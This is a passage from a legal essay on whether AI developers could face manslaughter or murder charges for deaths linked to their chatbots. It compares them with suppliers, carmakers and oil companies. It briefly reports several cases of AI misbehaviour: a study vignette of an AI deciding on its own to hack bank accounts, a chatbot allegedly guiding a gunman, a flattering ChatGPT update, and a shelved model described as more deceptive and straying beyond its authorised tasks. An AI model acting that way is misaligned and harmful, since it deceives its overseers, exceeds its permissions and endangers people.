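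The difficulty is intent, because Florida's standard jury instruction requires that the defendant consciously intended the crime to happen and meant his words or acts to assist it. Ramsden and Loring (2026), in *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers*, would consider whether a developer meant its AI to help with crime, expected criminals to use it, or chose to overlook an obvious danger. Only the first of these clearly satisfies Florida's instruction. Conscious disregard of a risk is recklessness, which belongs in a manslaughter charge.

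Every large business knows that some of its customers commit crimes. *People v. Lauria*, decided by the California Court of Appeal in 1967, is the classic discussion of when that knowledge makes the business criminally liable. Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service. He admitted knowing that some of his customers were prostitutes, including one who paid for 500 calls a month and whose services he had used himself. He told the police that he had only nine or ten such customers, while a competitor had 60 or 70, and that he tolerated them as long as they paid their bills. Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit prostitution.

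The court held that knowledge alone was not enough for a misdemeanour such as prostitution. Lauria also had to intend to further the crime. A jury could infer that intent from knowledge if the supplier charged criminals inflated prices, if his product had no legitimate use, or if criminals bought far more than honest customers would or made up a large share of his business. None of these conditions applied to Lauria, and none applies to a general-purpose chatbot, since users who plan a murder pay the same subscription as everyone else and most users have never planned a crime. Sheppard concludes that AI developers would have a defence much like Lauria's.

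The defence may not cover felonies, because the court expressly left open what the rule should be for them. It suggested that knowledge alone might make someone guilty if he kept providing an answering service that he knew kidnappers were using to collect a ransom, or sold petrol to a customer he knew was making firebombs for terrorists. If an employee read a user's detailed plan for a school shooting and left the account running, the company could not safely rely on *Lauria*. OpenAI's staff read the Tumbler Ridge attacker's violent conversations, but the company banned that account eight months before the attack. A company that knows only that a few unidentified people among its hundreds of millions of users are planning murders is more like a petrol station owner who knows that arsonists exist.

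The nature of the product also matters. The California court contrasted two U.S. Supreme Court cases. In one, businesses that sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers were not part of the distillers' conspiracy. In the other, a drug wholesaler was guilty after selling a small-town doctor more than 300 times the morphine he would normally need. Sellers of dangerous goods have to be more careful about their customers. A chatbot that helps with homework seems closer to sugar, and a model that can give expert help with a biological weapon seems closer to morphine. Even then, a prosecutor would want evidence like the doctor's orders to show that the company knew what a particular customer was doing.

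### Backpage, FedEx and "neutral tools"

Just Security compares two federal prosecutions that illustrate the difference between tolerating crime and taking part in it. When the Justice Department seized the classified-advertising site Backpage in 2018, it called the site the leading forum for prostitution ads. According to the indictment, Backpage's staff removed explicit wording from ads and then published them, coached advertisers on getting past moderation, and limited how many reports of child exploitation they sent to the authorities. The chief executive and the sales and marketing director pleaded guilty. In 2023 a jury convicted three other executives, one of them only of money laundering. The main charges required an intent to promote or facilitate the crime, similar to the intent for aiding and abetting, though that was not formally the charge.

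Prosecutors charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings from federal agencies and Congress. UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. The government dropped the FedEx case four days into the 2016 trial. The judge had asked to hear from two federal drug agents who were in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. FedEx had treated the pharmacies like its other customers, while Backpage had adapted its service to people breaking the law.

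Just Security identifies three differences between the companies: how detailed their help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the business was built around the crime. AI developers resemble FedEx on the last two, but a chatbot is more like Backpage on the first, because it can answer a would-be killer's questions one by one. ChatGPT allegedly told the Florida gunman how to operate his weapon minutes before he used it. But detailed help is evidence of intent because a person who gives it usually knows what he is doing and means to do it, and nobody at OpenAI chose to give that user that answer.

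The U.S. Supreme Court was similarly cautious in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the Islamic State, which used their platforms. The Court ruled unanimously for the companies, holding that aiding and abetting required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and that providing a generally available service while failing to remove terrorists was not enough. This was a civil case, but criminal courts are unlikely to require less. A prosecutor could argue that a chatbot composes advice itself, whereas Twitter carried messages written by terrorists, but that difference would not show that the developer intended to help the user kill.

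The Justice Department has publicly taken the same position. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its Criminal Division, said that developers of "neutral tools" who have no criminal intent should generally not be responsible for other people's misuse of them. He added that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about cryptocurrency software, but he also described the law as technology-neutral. According to Just Security, the speech suggests that federal charges against AI developers are unlikely without clear evidence of criminal intent. The speech does not bind later officials or state prosecutors, who bring most homicide cases.

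### Recklessness without a shared purpose

These supplier cases don't protect a company from a charge that its own recklessness killed someone. The Crumbley parents did not want their son to shoot anyone, so a charge of aiding the murders would probably have failed. Juries instead convicted them of manslaughter for their own carelessness. Indiana's prosecution of Ford over the Pinto fires also alleged recklessness rather than intent to kill.

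To charge a developer as an accomplice, prosecutors need proof that someone at the company shared the killer's aim, which they will not find at an ordinary AI company. A manslaughter charge doesn't require that proof, but prosecutors must show that the company caused the death, despite the user's free choice and the likelihood that he would have killed without the chatbot. Manslaughter is clearly the better charge in most AI cases, because documents might at least show that executives knew of a danger.

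Ramsden and Loring cite a recent civil verdict against Meta in New Mexico as an example of the necessary evidence. Jurors saw proof that the company knew of specific, continuing harm to children, received repeated warnings, kept the design choices that contributed to it, and misrepresented its safety to the public. The same pattern in an AI company's records would support a finding of recklessness, but it would not show that anyone wanted a user to commit murder.

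Sheppard considers a possible middle way in the U.S. Supreme Court's rulings on felony murder, under which an accomplice to a felony can be punished for a killing if he showed reckless indifference to human life. A chatbot is certainly indifferent, but she concludes that the rule cannot apply to it because it lacks the guilty mind that the underlying felony requires. Prosecutors would face a similar obstacle in charging the people who made the chatbot, because they would first have to prove that those people were guilty of taking part in the felony, which again raises the problem of intent.

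### How ordinary people divide the blame

Proximate cause is usually a question for the jury, and jurors bring their own sense of who caused what. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with British and American participants recruited online. In each, participants read about hundreds of hacked bank accounts and rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss and how much blame it deserved.

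People's ratings of who caused the loss depended heavily on whether the user had ordered the hack. In the first experiment, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI system to "generate money quickly" and that the system had decided on its own to hack the accounts. They gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the loss and the user 42. In the second, with about 160 people, some read instead that the user had ordered the hack. They gave the user 82 and the AI 62.

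The third experiment, also with 160 people, reversed the roles and is closer to the case of a chatbot that encourages a killer. When the AI told a man to make money quickly and he chose to hack the bank, participants rated his causal role at 93 and the AI's at 27. When the AI explicitly told him to hack the bank, the AI's rating rose to 56 and his fell only to 84. Participants, like the judge in *Carter*, distinguished between vague encouragement and a direct instruction, although they held the man mainly responsible in both cases.

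The fourth experiment added the developer, with 81 people reading one story and 78 the other. In one, the user ordered the hack, and the developer had released the system to beat its competitors after tests showed that it could suggest attacks on banks. In the other, the user asked only for money, and the developer had not done enough safety testing.

| Story | Rating | User | AI system | Developer |
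|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack; developer ignored a test result | Cause | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| | Blame | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks only for money; developer did too little testing | Cause | 38 | 73 | 82 |
| | Blame | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The participants' judgments should encourage prosecutors. Even when a malicious user gave the order, participants rated the developer's causal role almost as high as the user's, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm. They do not seem to have followed Hart and Honoré's rule that a free and deliberate act breaks the causal chain.

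The result is of limited use for predicting a homicide verdict. Both developers in the stories had done something plainly wrong, so the experiment does not show how people would judge a careful company whose safeguards a user had defeated. The harm was financial, and participants had no instructions on proximate cause or reasonable doubt. They could also give everyone a high score, whereas a juror has to decide whether one defendant is guilty. In a fifth experiment, with 160 people, splitting the AI into a language model and a separate tool that carried out its plans lowered participants' ratings of the user when he had asked only for money. So a lawyer's description of the system may affect how jurors see the people around it.

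Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, found that people sometimes blame the AI itself, which favours the defence. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civil cases. Each judged two of four stories, which included a fake kidnapping and a loss of business data, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company running the AI and the AI. About 36 percent gave the AI some of the fault in at least one story. One participant put 65 percent of the fault on an AI that had deleted a company's data and none on the firm that ran it, because the firm "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

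The researchers then told the participants that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, part of its share went to the victim or the user instead of to the company. On a stricter count, which ignores increases that only kept everyone's shares in proportion, this happened in 26 of 95 judgments.

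Criminal juries do not divide fault into percentages, and a gunman's guilt does not reduce a company's. But a juror who thinks that the AI acted on its own, and that the user bears any remaining blame, is unlikely to find that the company caused the death. Some participants who blamed the AI described it as having a degree of autonomy, which is the view the defence would want jurors to take at a trial. Others said that it could do only what the company allowed, which would help the prosecutor.

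## Does knowing that some people will die make a developer reckless?

A company document that predicts deaths does not by itself prove the recklessness that a manslaughter charge against a developer requires. Carmakers, drug companies and road builders expect their work to kill a few people, and almost nobody considers them criminals for it. Under the Model Penal Code, the developer must have consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death, in a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Prosecutors may find it fairly easy to prove that a company with hundreds of millions of users was aware of the risk. The harder question will usually be whether the company could have prevented the deaths at a reasonable cost and chose not to.

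### Warnings, tests and worried staff

A person can be aware of a risk while hoping nothing will go wrong. But a general belief that AI is dangerous is not enough to make a developer reckless, because the death normally has to fall within the risk the defendant knew about.

Executives' public warnings about AI are of limited value as evidence of recklessness. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If terrorists used a model to plan a biological attack, its maker's chief executive could hardly claim never to have considered that risk. But the statement would prove very little if a teenager killed himself after talking to a chatbot, because someone can worry about engineered plagues without considering suicidal users.

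A company might present its warnings as a sign of good faith. According to Arkush and Braman, the oil companies knew of the danger and misled the public about it. Openness is a good answer to a charge of fraud, but it doesn't answer a charge of recklessness, because a warning is evidence that the company knew of the risk. In the same way, a driver who tells his passengers that he is too drunk to drive, and then drives, has shown that he knew the danger.

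Executives often argue that if they stopped, less careful competitors would carry on. I doubt a court would accept this by itself, since most people who take a reckless risk could point to someone else who would have taken it. The argument would be stronger if the company could show that its presence had made the whole industry safer.

Four advocacy groups have already based a lawsuit on such warnings, asking the San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026 to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the complaint relies on cyberattacks by AI systems and on the companies' own acknowledgements that the technology might one day destroy humanity. One of the groups is Public Citizen, whose climate programme is run by David Arkush, co-author of *Climate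 Homicide*. Public Citizen's announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), presents the suit as an attempt to stop systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint lists five practices, including the development of superintelligence and of AI systems that improve themselves. The groups do not have to prove that any company has killed anyone or that anyone there had a guilty mind, but they must show that they lost money or property because of these practices, which may be difficult. No court had ruled on the claims by mid-November.

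The suit could still help a prosecutor. It collects the companies' warnings in one public document, and if a judge lets the suit go ahead, the groups can demand internal records that a prosecutor would also want.

Safety frameworks are published policies that list the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and the safeguards it will require, so they are more specific than speeches. Following its framework gives a company good evidence of care, but if the company breaks it, a prosecutor can cite it as the company's own standard of care. The frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes, however. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that slightly raised the suicide rate could pass every test in a policy like that.

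Test results are closest to the facts of a diffuse-death case. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT much more flattering and agreeable, then withdrew it within days. The company later admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, and that it released the update anyway because its other tests and a trial with users looked good. OpenAI could cite the quick withdrawal as evidence of care. A tester's feeling that something is off is not awareness that people may die, so the episode would matter more in a case about a later model with the same fault.

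Staff concerns raise the question of whose awareness of the risk counts. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November, that many people at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen sources. An engineer who warns of a risk is not reckless, because she has not disregarded it. A prosecutor would need to identify a manager who received her warning and could have acted on it. The companies have also held these models back, as a careful company would. The same concerns would be far more damaging if a company released one of the models anyway and people died.

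OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the best recent evidence of a developer taking care. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company had abandoned a planned October release because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Few jurors would call a company indifferent after it gave up a finished product. But the decision also shows that OpenAI can detect such faults and stop a release, so it would struggle to explain releasing a later model with similar results.

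A company cannot protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts. Just Security notes that prosecutors can prove a mental state through such avoidance, which is called wilful blindness. In a 2011 patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court required proof that the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A company might meet that test if it cancelled a study of suicidal users because it feared the results. It would not if it had never thought of doing the study, though it could still be criminally negligent. Developers may still worry that testing creates evidence against them.

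### The road builder who knows that workers will die

A firm that builds a long tunnel or a motorway can be almost sure that somebody will die during the work, however careful it is. Under the Code, a person who is practically certain that his conduct will cause a death acts knowingly, and a knowing killing is murder. Read literally, this would make the head of a large construction company guilty of murder every few years. No prosecutor reads it that way, but the reason is hard to explain.

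In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons distinguishes individualised knowledge, where a person knows that his act will harm a particular victim, from statistical knowledge, where he knows only that an activity will harm some of the many people exposed to it. Simons argues that someone who goes ahead with only statistical knowledge is usually much less culpable, and often not culpable at all.

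The certainty in these cases comes from adding up small risks over many people or a long time. If a company is allowed to expose one worker to a small risk for one day, with proper precautions, it does not become a murderer by employing 5,000 workers for six years and treating each of them as well as the first.

American tort law has a similar limit. Someone who is substantially certain he will cause harm normally counts as causing it intentionally. But the official comments to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* suggest reserving this rule for harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small group of people in a localised area.

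The hypothetical chatbot company looks much like the road builder. With 280 extra suicides a year among 100 million users, the average user's added risk is about 1 in 357,000. An American's annual risk of dying on the roads is roughly 40 times higher. If the company has taken reasonable precautions, Simons's analysis should protect it from a charge of knowing murder, since a death is certain only because the company has so many users.

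Under this analysis, the company has a weaker defense when it can tell which users are in danger. Suppose its software flags 10,000 users who have described a suicide plan, and its own research indicates that the chatbot's answers will cause 200 of them to die. Each flagged user then has a 1 in 50 chance of dying because of the chatbot, which is no longer a trivial risk. The company still does not know which 200 will die, but it has a list of the accounts at risk.

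Simons's reasoning also does not rule out manslaughter. The road builder knows that its work may kill, but it is not reckless, because the risk is justified. If it refused to buy safety harnesses, a prosecutor could charge it with manslaughter even though it still would not know which worker would fall.

The chatbot company might argue instead that a risk of 1 in 357,000 is not substantial. The Code sets no numerical threshold, but recklessness concerns the risk that someone will die, not each person's individual risk. In 1982, somebody put cyanide into capsules of the painkiller Tylenol on shop shelves around Chicago, and seven people died. The poisoner clearly took a substantial risk with human life, even though each shopper's risk was minute.

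If the law counts a company's total risk, nearly every large company runs a substantial risk of killing someone. Most are still not reckless, because the risk is justified.

### Lives saved

Suppose the chatbot causes 280 suicides a year but also talks 400 other users out of killing themselves. There would then be 13,880 suicides among its users, 120 fewer than without it.

The 400 rescues would not cancel any of the 280 deaths, but they matter a great deal to whether running the chatbot was unjustifiable, because jurors have to consider the nature and purpose of the defendant's conduct. On these figures, the average user is safer with the chatbot than without it. A company that offered it for that reason would not be reckless, even though it knew the chatbot would cause some deaths. Doctors use the same reasoning when they give vaccines that have rare fatal side effects.

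The defence is limited because the company could also make the chatbot safer. Suppose a cheap safeguard would have prevented 200 of the 280 deaths without affecting any of the rescues. The company would have no good reason for leaving it out, and the 400 rescues would not justify those 200 deaths. Similarly, a hospital that saves thousands of patients can still be reckless if it does not sterilise its instruments.

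Now suppose the safeguard works by ending any conversation about suicide. It still prevents 200 deaths a year, but it also stops the chatbot from making 250 of its 400 rescues. Leaving the safeguard out would save 50 more lives a year than including it, and would be justified. A jury would need to know both the deaths prevented and the rescues lost to tell these cases apart, and no company could currently supply those figures with any confidence.

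Averages can also hide who bears the risk. If the chatbot saved 400 adults and caused the deaths of 280 teenagers, no teenager would be safer for using it. The company could still save those adults without offering the chatbot to teenagers, so saving them would not justify the danger to teenagers.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has better evidence for this defence than any chatbot company. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A prosecutor who called Waymo reckless merely for putting the cars on the road would almost certainly lose.

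The figures cover injuries, though, and it is too early to say the same of deaths. The American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles implies only about three deaths over that distance, too few for a reliable comparison.

A good average safety record would also be a poor defence if a car killed someone because of a fault that Waymo had known about and ignored. In November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country after several of its cars had entered a construction closure. If it had carried on and a car had then killed a road worker, the prosecutor would have asked about that fault, not about the other 270 million miles.

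Jurors tend to dislike it when companies weigh lives in this way. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist Kip Viscusi gave mock jurors cases about carmakers and found that they tended to punish a company more heavily if it had compared the cost of a repair with the lives it would save. The document that most damaged Ford's reputation in the Pinto affair was a memo that valued a life at $200,000, although it concerned rollover fires in American cars generally, not Pintos struck from behind. A developer that calculated how many suicides its safeguard would prevent, and how many rescues it would lose, would be doing what a careful company should, but a prosecutor would want to show the jury that calculation.

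### Does it help to do what everyone else does?

A developer will probably argue that any lapse was not a gross departure from normal care, because its competitors did the same. In a civil case that is only a partial defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had carried working radios and heard the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A federal appeals court held the owner liable anyway, and Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices.

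The argument should work better in a criminal case, which requires gross carelessness. Ford's lawyers told the Indiana jury that the Pinto was about as safe as other small cars of its day. The jury acquitted Ford, although the case also depended on how quickly the company had tried to recall the cars.

Surgeons and carmakers can cite decades of common practice, while frontier developers can cite only what a handful of rivals have done over a few years, when competition gave each of them reasons to hurry. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If several developers lowered their standards in response to one another, their common practice would be weak evidence of what a law-abiding person would do. The plaintiffs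 in the November suit instead compare AI with other industries. In a passage that Swenson quotes, they complain that no other industry is allowed to treat "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

A company faces a much greater legal risk if its safeguards fall behind its competitors'. If most chatbots put suicidal users in touch with a crisis line and one did not, jurors would have an obvious standard to judge it by. The firearm safeguards that 21 prosecutors requested in December 2026 could become another standard if most companies adopt them.

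In England, the 2007 Act on corporate manslaughter allows jurors to consider whether "accepted practices within the organisation" encouraged the breach or led people to tolerate it. If a developer routinely released models before its testers had finished, that routine would be no excuse and could count against the company.

### When recklessness becomes murder

Most unintended killings by a developer would be manslaughter at worst. For murder, the prosecutor has to show extreme indifference to human life, and two cases with very different defendants give an idea of how extreme it must be.

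In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), a Supreme Court of Pennsylvania case, 17-year-old James Malone suggested a game of "Russian poker" to his 13-year-old friend William Long, who told him to go ahead. Malone held a revolver with one bullet in its five chambers against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. He said he had placed the bullet where he thought it would not fire. The jury accepted that he had not meant to kill but convicted him of second-degree murder for killing Long, and he received a sentence of five to ten years.

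The court upheld the conviction. It put the chance of a fatal shot at 60 percent or more, which is what three pulls on a five-chamber gun would give, and described what Malone did as an "uncalled-for act" that showed callous disregard for the harm it was likely to do. It did not matter that Malone had no motive and liked his victim. This kind of murder also does not require a particular victim. The court quoted the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who considered it murder to coolly fire a gun into a crowd.

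Blackstone's example helps a prosecutor of diffuse deaths, but the rest of *Malone* does not. Long had a 3 in 5 chance of dying, while a chatbot user's added risk is 1 in 357,000. The company's expected death toll is far higher, at 280 compared with 0.6 in *Malone*. But "uncalled-for", a fair description of Russian poker, which was of no use to anyone, doesn't fit a chatbot that millions of people use for homework and office work well.

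In California the boundary between involuntary manslaughter and murder depends more on awareness. Involuntary manslaughter there requires only criminal negligence, so proof that a defendant knew he was endangering life can support a murder charge. *People v. Knoller* (Supreme Court of California, 2007) shows how much he has to know. The woman who gave Marjorie Knoller the dogs had warned her that they had killed sheep. A vet wrote that they would be "a liability in any household" and mentioned a boy who had lost an arm to large dogs. Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, then ignored advice to muzzle and train the dogs, through roughly 30 incidents, before the dogs killed a neighbour.

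The jury convicted Knoller of murder, but the trial judge ordered a new trial on that charge. He was sure she had known the dogs would hurt somebody, but not that she had known they would probably kill, and he believed her when she said she had no idea the dog could do such a thing. The Court of Appeal reversed him, holding that awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. The state's highest court rejected both views. It held that Knoller had to know she was endangering someone's life, but not that a death was likely.

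Another judge then reconsidered the evidence under that test and restored the murder conviction. Knoller had served about half of a four-year sentence for manslaughter and had been free since 2004, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attorney gets 15 years in dog mauling*. In 2008 she went back to prison for 15 years to life.

*Knoller* would count against a developer that had ignored near misses. The dogs in that case had never killed anyone, so a company whose records described users who had survived suicide attempts could not claim that it had no warning before the first death. But a company that knew only that its chatbot made people lonely or dependent would not meet the test, because it would not know of a danger to life. In *People v. Reyes* (2023), the same court also stressed that the act itself must carry a high probability of death, which releasing an ordinary chatbot does not.

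A murder charge would become realistic only on much worse facts. For example, a company might learn that one feature was driving a flagged group of users to suicide, and keep it because those users stayed subscribed for longer, even though its engineers could switch it off in an afternoon. Jurors would then be judging the company's response to a specific warning. Knoller's jurors considered similar evidence, including that her husband replied "Um, interesting" when a neighbour said one of her dogs had bitten him in the hallway.

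## What does the case for prosecuting oil companies show?

Nobody has published evidence against an AI company like the evidence against Knoller. Arkush and Braman think worse evidence against oil companies is already public. In *Climate Homicide*, first posted in January 2023, they argue that American prosecutors could charge the companies with every grade of homicide short of first-degree murder, which they do not assess. The paper is the fullest attempt so far to build a homicide case on diffuse deaths, though no American prosecutor appears to have charged an oil company over a climate death by late 2026.

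### The argument

Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Oil companies produced, advertised and sold fossil fuels, and misled the public, shareholders and lawmakers about the danger.
2. Climate change is killing people in the United States.
3. The companies' conduct contributed to those deaths or hastened them.
4. Deaths of this kind were a foreseeable result.
5. The companies knew of the risk and carried on, or at the very least should have known.
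6. Causing a death in that state of mind is criminal homicide.

Arkush and Braman treat the deaths as a side effect of the pursuit of profit. Their case for prosecution does not require anyone to have wanted a death.

The evidence about what the companies knew comes largely from the industry's own files. In 1980 a task force of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, projected a "barely noticeable" rise of 1°C by 2005, a rise of 2.5°C by 2038 with major economic consequences, and a rise of 5°C by 2067 with "globally catastrophic effects". Exxon's scientists reached similar conclusions and published many of them.

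In public, however, the companies cast doubt on climate science. In 1996 Exxon said the evidence that humans affect the climate was inconclusive. The next year its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said the earth was cooler than 20 years before, although 1997 was then the hottest year on record. In 1998 the Institute drafted a plan to defeat the Kyoto Protocol, an international climate treaty, by raising doubts about whether the climate was changing. Meanwhile the companies were designing their own platforms and refineries to cope with higher seas and stronger storms. Jurors would probably find this fact the most damaging, because it suggests that the companies believed the science when their own property was at stake.

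The 1980 minutes are less useful to a prosecutor than the phrase "globally catastrophic" suggests, because the task force put the catastrophe in 2067. A defence lawyer could argue that its members did not foresee deaths in the 2020s. Public Citizen quotes another industry document that mentions "suffering and death due to thermal extremes", which is much closer to what a prosecutor of heat deaths would need.

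The number of deaths is uncertain. One study that Arkush and Braman cite attributes 35 percent of heat deaths in a group of American cities to climate change, or 1,110 a year. Another puts the national figure at 12,000 a year. In their own summary of the facts, Arkush and Braman claim only "at least scores". Even the 35 percent figure would be a problem for a prosecutor, because any one of the heat deaths in those cities would more likely than not have happened anyway.

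### "Others would have sold it" and "customers burned it"

An oil company would say that if it had stopped selling, its competitors would have sold the same oil. Arkush and Braman reply that most state courts count a defendant's act as a cause if it contributed to a death or hastened it, and that nobody escapes a homicide charge by showing that someone else would have done the same.

The first half of the reply answers the defense that others polluted too, but it does not fully answer the defense that the company's own departure from the market would have changed nothing. If a competitor had sold the same fuel to the same drivers, the air would hold the same carbon and the heat wave would have arrived on the same day. Under a literal reading of the but-for test that the Supreme Court applied in *Burrage*, the company would be acquitted on those facts, so the reply works only in a state that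 accepts a contributing cause. Arkush and Braman also suggest charging a large group of companies jointly with conspiracy or racketeering. The company could then no longer point to most of its competitors, though a county prosecutor could hardly put Saudi Arabia's state oil company on trial.

An oil company would also blame the customers who burned its fuel. The case for prosecution includes three answers. First, a later act breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable, and customers used the fuel as the companies intended. Second, someone who acts because he has been deceived does not break the chain, so the law would treat misled customers as the companies' instruments. Third, a person can remain liable despite someone else's later carelessness if the careless act was a response to what he did. For example, a man who wounds someone can be guilty of homicide if a doctor then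 treats the wound negligently and the patient dies.

The answer about foreseeable use is the best of these, because people buy petrol to burn it. The answer about deception gets weaker with time. Most people have heard about climate change for at least twenty years and have kept buying petrol, so a company could argue that recent customers knew the risks.

### Borrowing the mental state from another crime

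A prosecutor who charged misdemeanor manslaughter or felony murder would not have to prove recklessness, because the guilty mind comes from an underlying crime. Several states are suing oil companies for fraud, racketeering or anti-competitive practices, and Arkush and Braman think any of these could serve as the underlying crime if a prosecutor proved it.

For a manslaughter charge based on a misdemeanor, most states require the misdemeanor to be recent enough to prosecute on its own. A prosecutor would therefore have to rely mainly on the companies' recent advertising about clean energy rather than their denials in the 1990s, which were their worst conduct. Where the misdemeanor must also be wrong in itself, *Climate Homicide* argues that a court could reasonably find that a fraud concealing a danger to millions of lives meets that requirement.

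Felony murder has more obstacles. No state lists fraud among the felonies that can support a murder charge, and no court has held that fraud is dangerous by definition. But the authors count 11 states, including Georgia, Texas and Virginia, where jurors decide whether a felony was dangerous based on how the defendant committed it. Missouri does not require the felony to be dangerous. Such rules can lead to surprising convictions, as when an Oklahoma jury convicted a man of murder after he bought vodka for his sister and her friend died of alcohol poisoning.

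In that case the friend drank the vodka. The fraud theory needs a much longer chain of events, in which the public would have learned the truth earlier, voters or regulators would have acted on it, emissions would have fallen, and a particular heat wave would have been milder. The link between the fraud and the deaths, which Arkush and Braman call "readily apparent", seems to be the least certain part of their case. Selling oil was lawful and useful, and it clearly added carbon to the air. Lying about it was neither lawful nor useful, but nobody can say with confidence how much carbon the lies added. The prosecutor needs one course of conduct that was both culpable and fatal, but Arkush and Braman tend to use the lies to prove culpability and the sales to prove that the companies caused deaths.

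### From a theory to a particular heat wave

In June 2024 Public Citizen followed with a model prosecution memo about specific deaths, *Charging Big Oil with Climate Homicide*, which covers the July 2023 heat wave in Maricopa County, Arizona. Its four writers are Regunberg, Arkush, Braman and Cindy Cho, who spent more than ten years as a federal prosecutor. Public Citizen's announcement, *New Memo Details Legal Case for Prosecuting Big Oil for Extreme Heat Deaths*, says that the heat killed 403 residents and that climate scientists had found it would have been "virtually impossible" without human-caused climate change. The memo considers charges of reckless manslaughter and second-degree murder.

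Focusing on a single heat wave solves much of the problem of diffuse deaths. The victims have names and death certificates, and the cause of death is not in dispute. If the heat wave could not have happened without climate change, the chance that climate change caused each death rises well above 35 percent. The case then resembles the Spanish toxic-oil case, where hardly anyone fell ill without the exposure.

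It does not solve the problem completely. Phoenix is hot every July, and some of the 403 would probably have died in a milder month. A Washington judge faced the same difficulty in 2026, in a civil case described below. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the judge first referred to whether a heat wave would have occurred without climate change, then clarified that the question was whether it would have "occurred as it did".

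Some local prosecutors have listened to the case for charging oil companies with homicide. Clark (2024), in *'Climate homicide' architects pitch theory to prosecutors*, reported that the district attorney of Middlesex County, Massachusetts, sent someone to a presentation at Harvard, and that staff of Philadelphia's district attorney, Larry Krasner, met the speakers. Krasner said his office "continues to explore legal avenues" for holding polluters to account, but it has announced no charges against an oil company since.

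Cho told the same audiences that she expected any prosecution to be slow and bitterly fought. She also thought a prosecutor would want to charge a person as well as a company, so that jurors could see who had made the decisions, and to show a link between that person and the harm. Her essay *Climate Prosecution as Climate Regulation* (Cho, 2025) still supports prosecution, arguing that the Supreme Court has obstructed meaningful regulation and that legally sound homicide cases could do some of a regulator's work where deaths are "directly traceable" to a company or an individual. Those conditions would rule out most climate deaths, and perhaps all of them if a prosecutor had to trace a death to one company.

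Public Citizen has moved towards crimes that do not require a death. In October 2024 it published a second memo, with a network of reform-minded prosecutors called Fair and Just Prosecution, on charging oil companies and their executives with reckless endangerment in New York. Clark's *New York officials back criminal charges for oil and gas companies* (2024) reports that several New York politicians supported it. Aaron Regunberg, the lead writer of the Arizona memo, told the National Observer (2024) that the New York case could be easier to make, and the Observer explained that manslaughter and murder have high standards for causation. This comes close to conceding that causation is the weak point of the homicide theory.

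The theory has made more progress in a civil court. Julie Leon died in the Pacific Northwest heat wave of June 2021, and her daughter Misti sued several oil companies for failing to warn the public and for deceptive advertising. On 8 July 2026 a Washington state judge refused to dismiss the suit, the first wrongful death case against the industry (Clark, 2026, *Judge advances first wrongful death lawsuit against oil industry*). The judge described the claims as "simple torts" that do not regulate future emissions, according to Regunberg's *The First Wrongful Death Suit Against Big Oil Is Not Going Their Way* (2026), an article in The New Republic. For the purposes of the ruling, the judge assumed that Misti Leon's allegations were true. She still has to prove them, though only to the civil standard, which is lower than the criminal one. Public Citizen responded by urging Washington's prosecutors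 to consider criminal investigations.

No criminal case had followed. The Center for Climate Integrity, which supports suits against oil companies, tracks cases in some twenty states in its *Big Oil Accountability Lawsuits*. The claims listed there range from public nuisance to wrongful death, and all are civil.

### Objections

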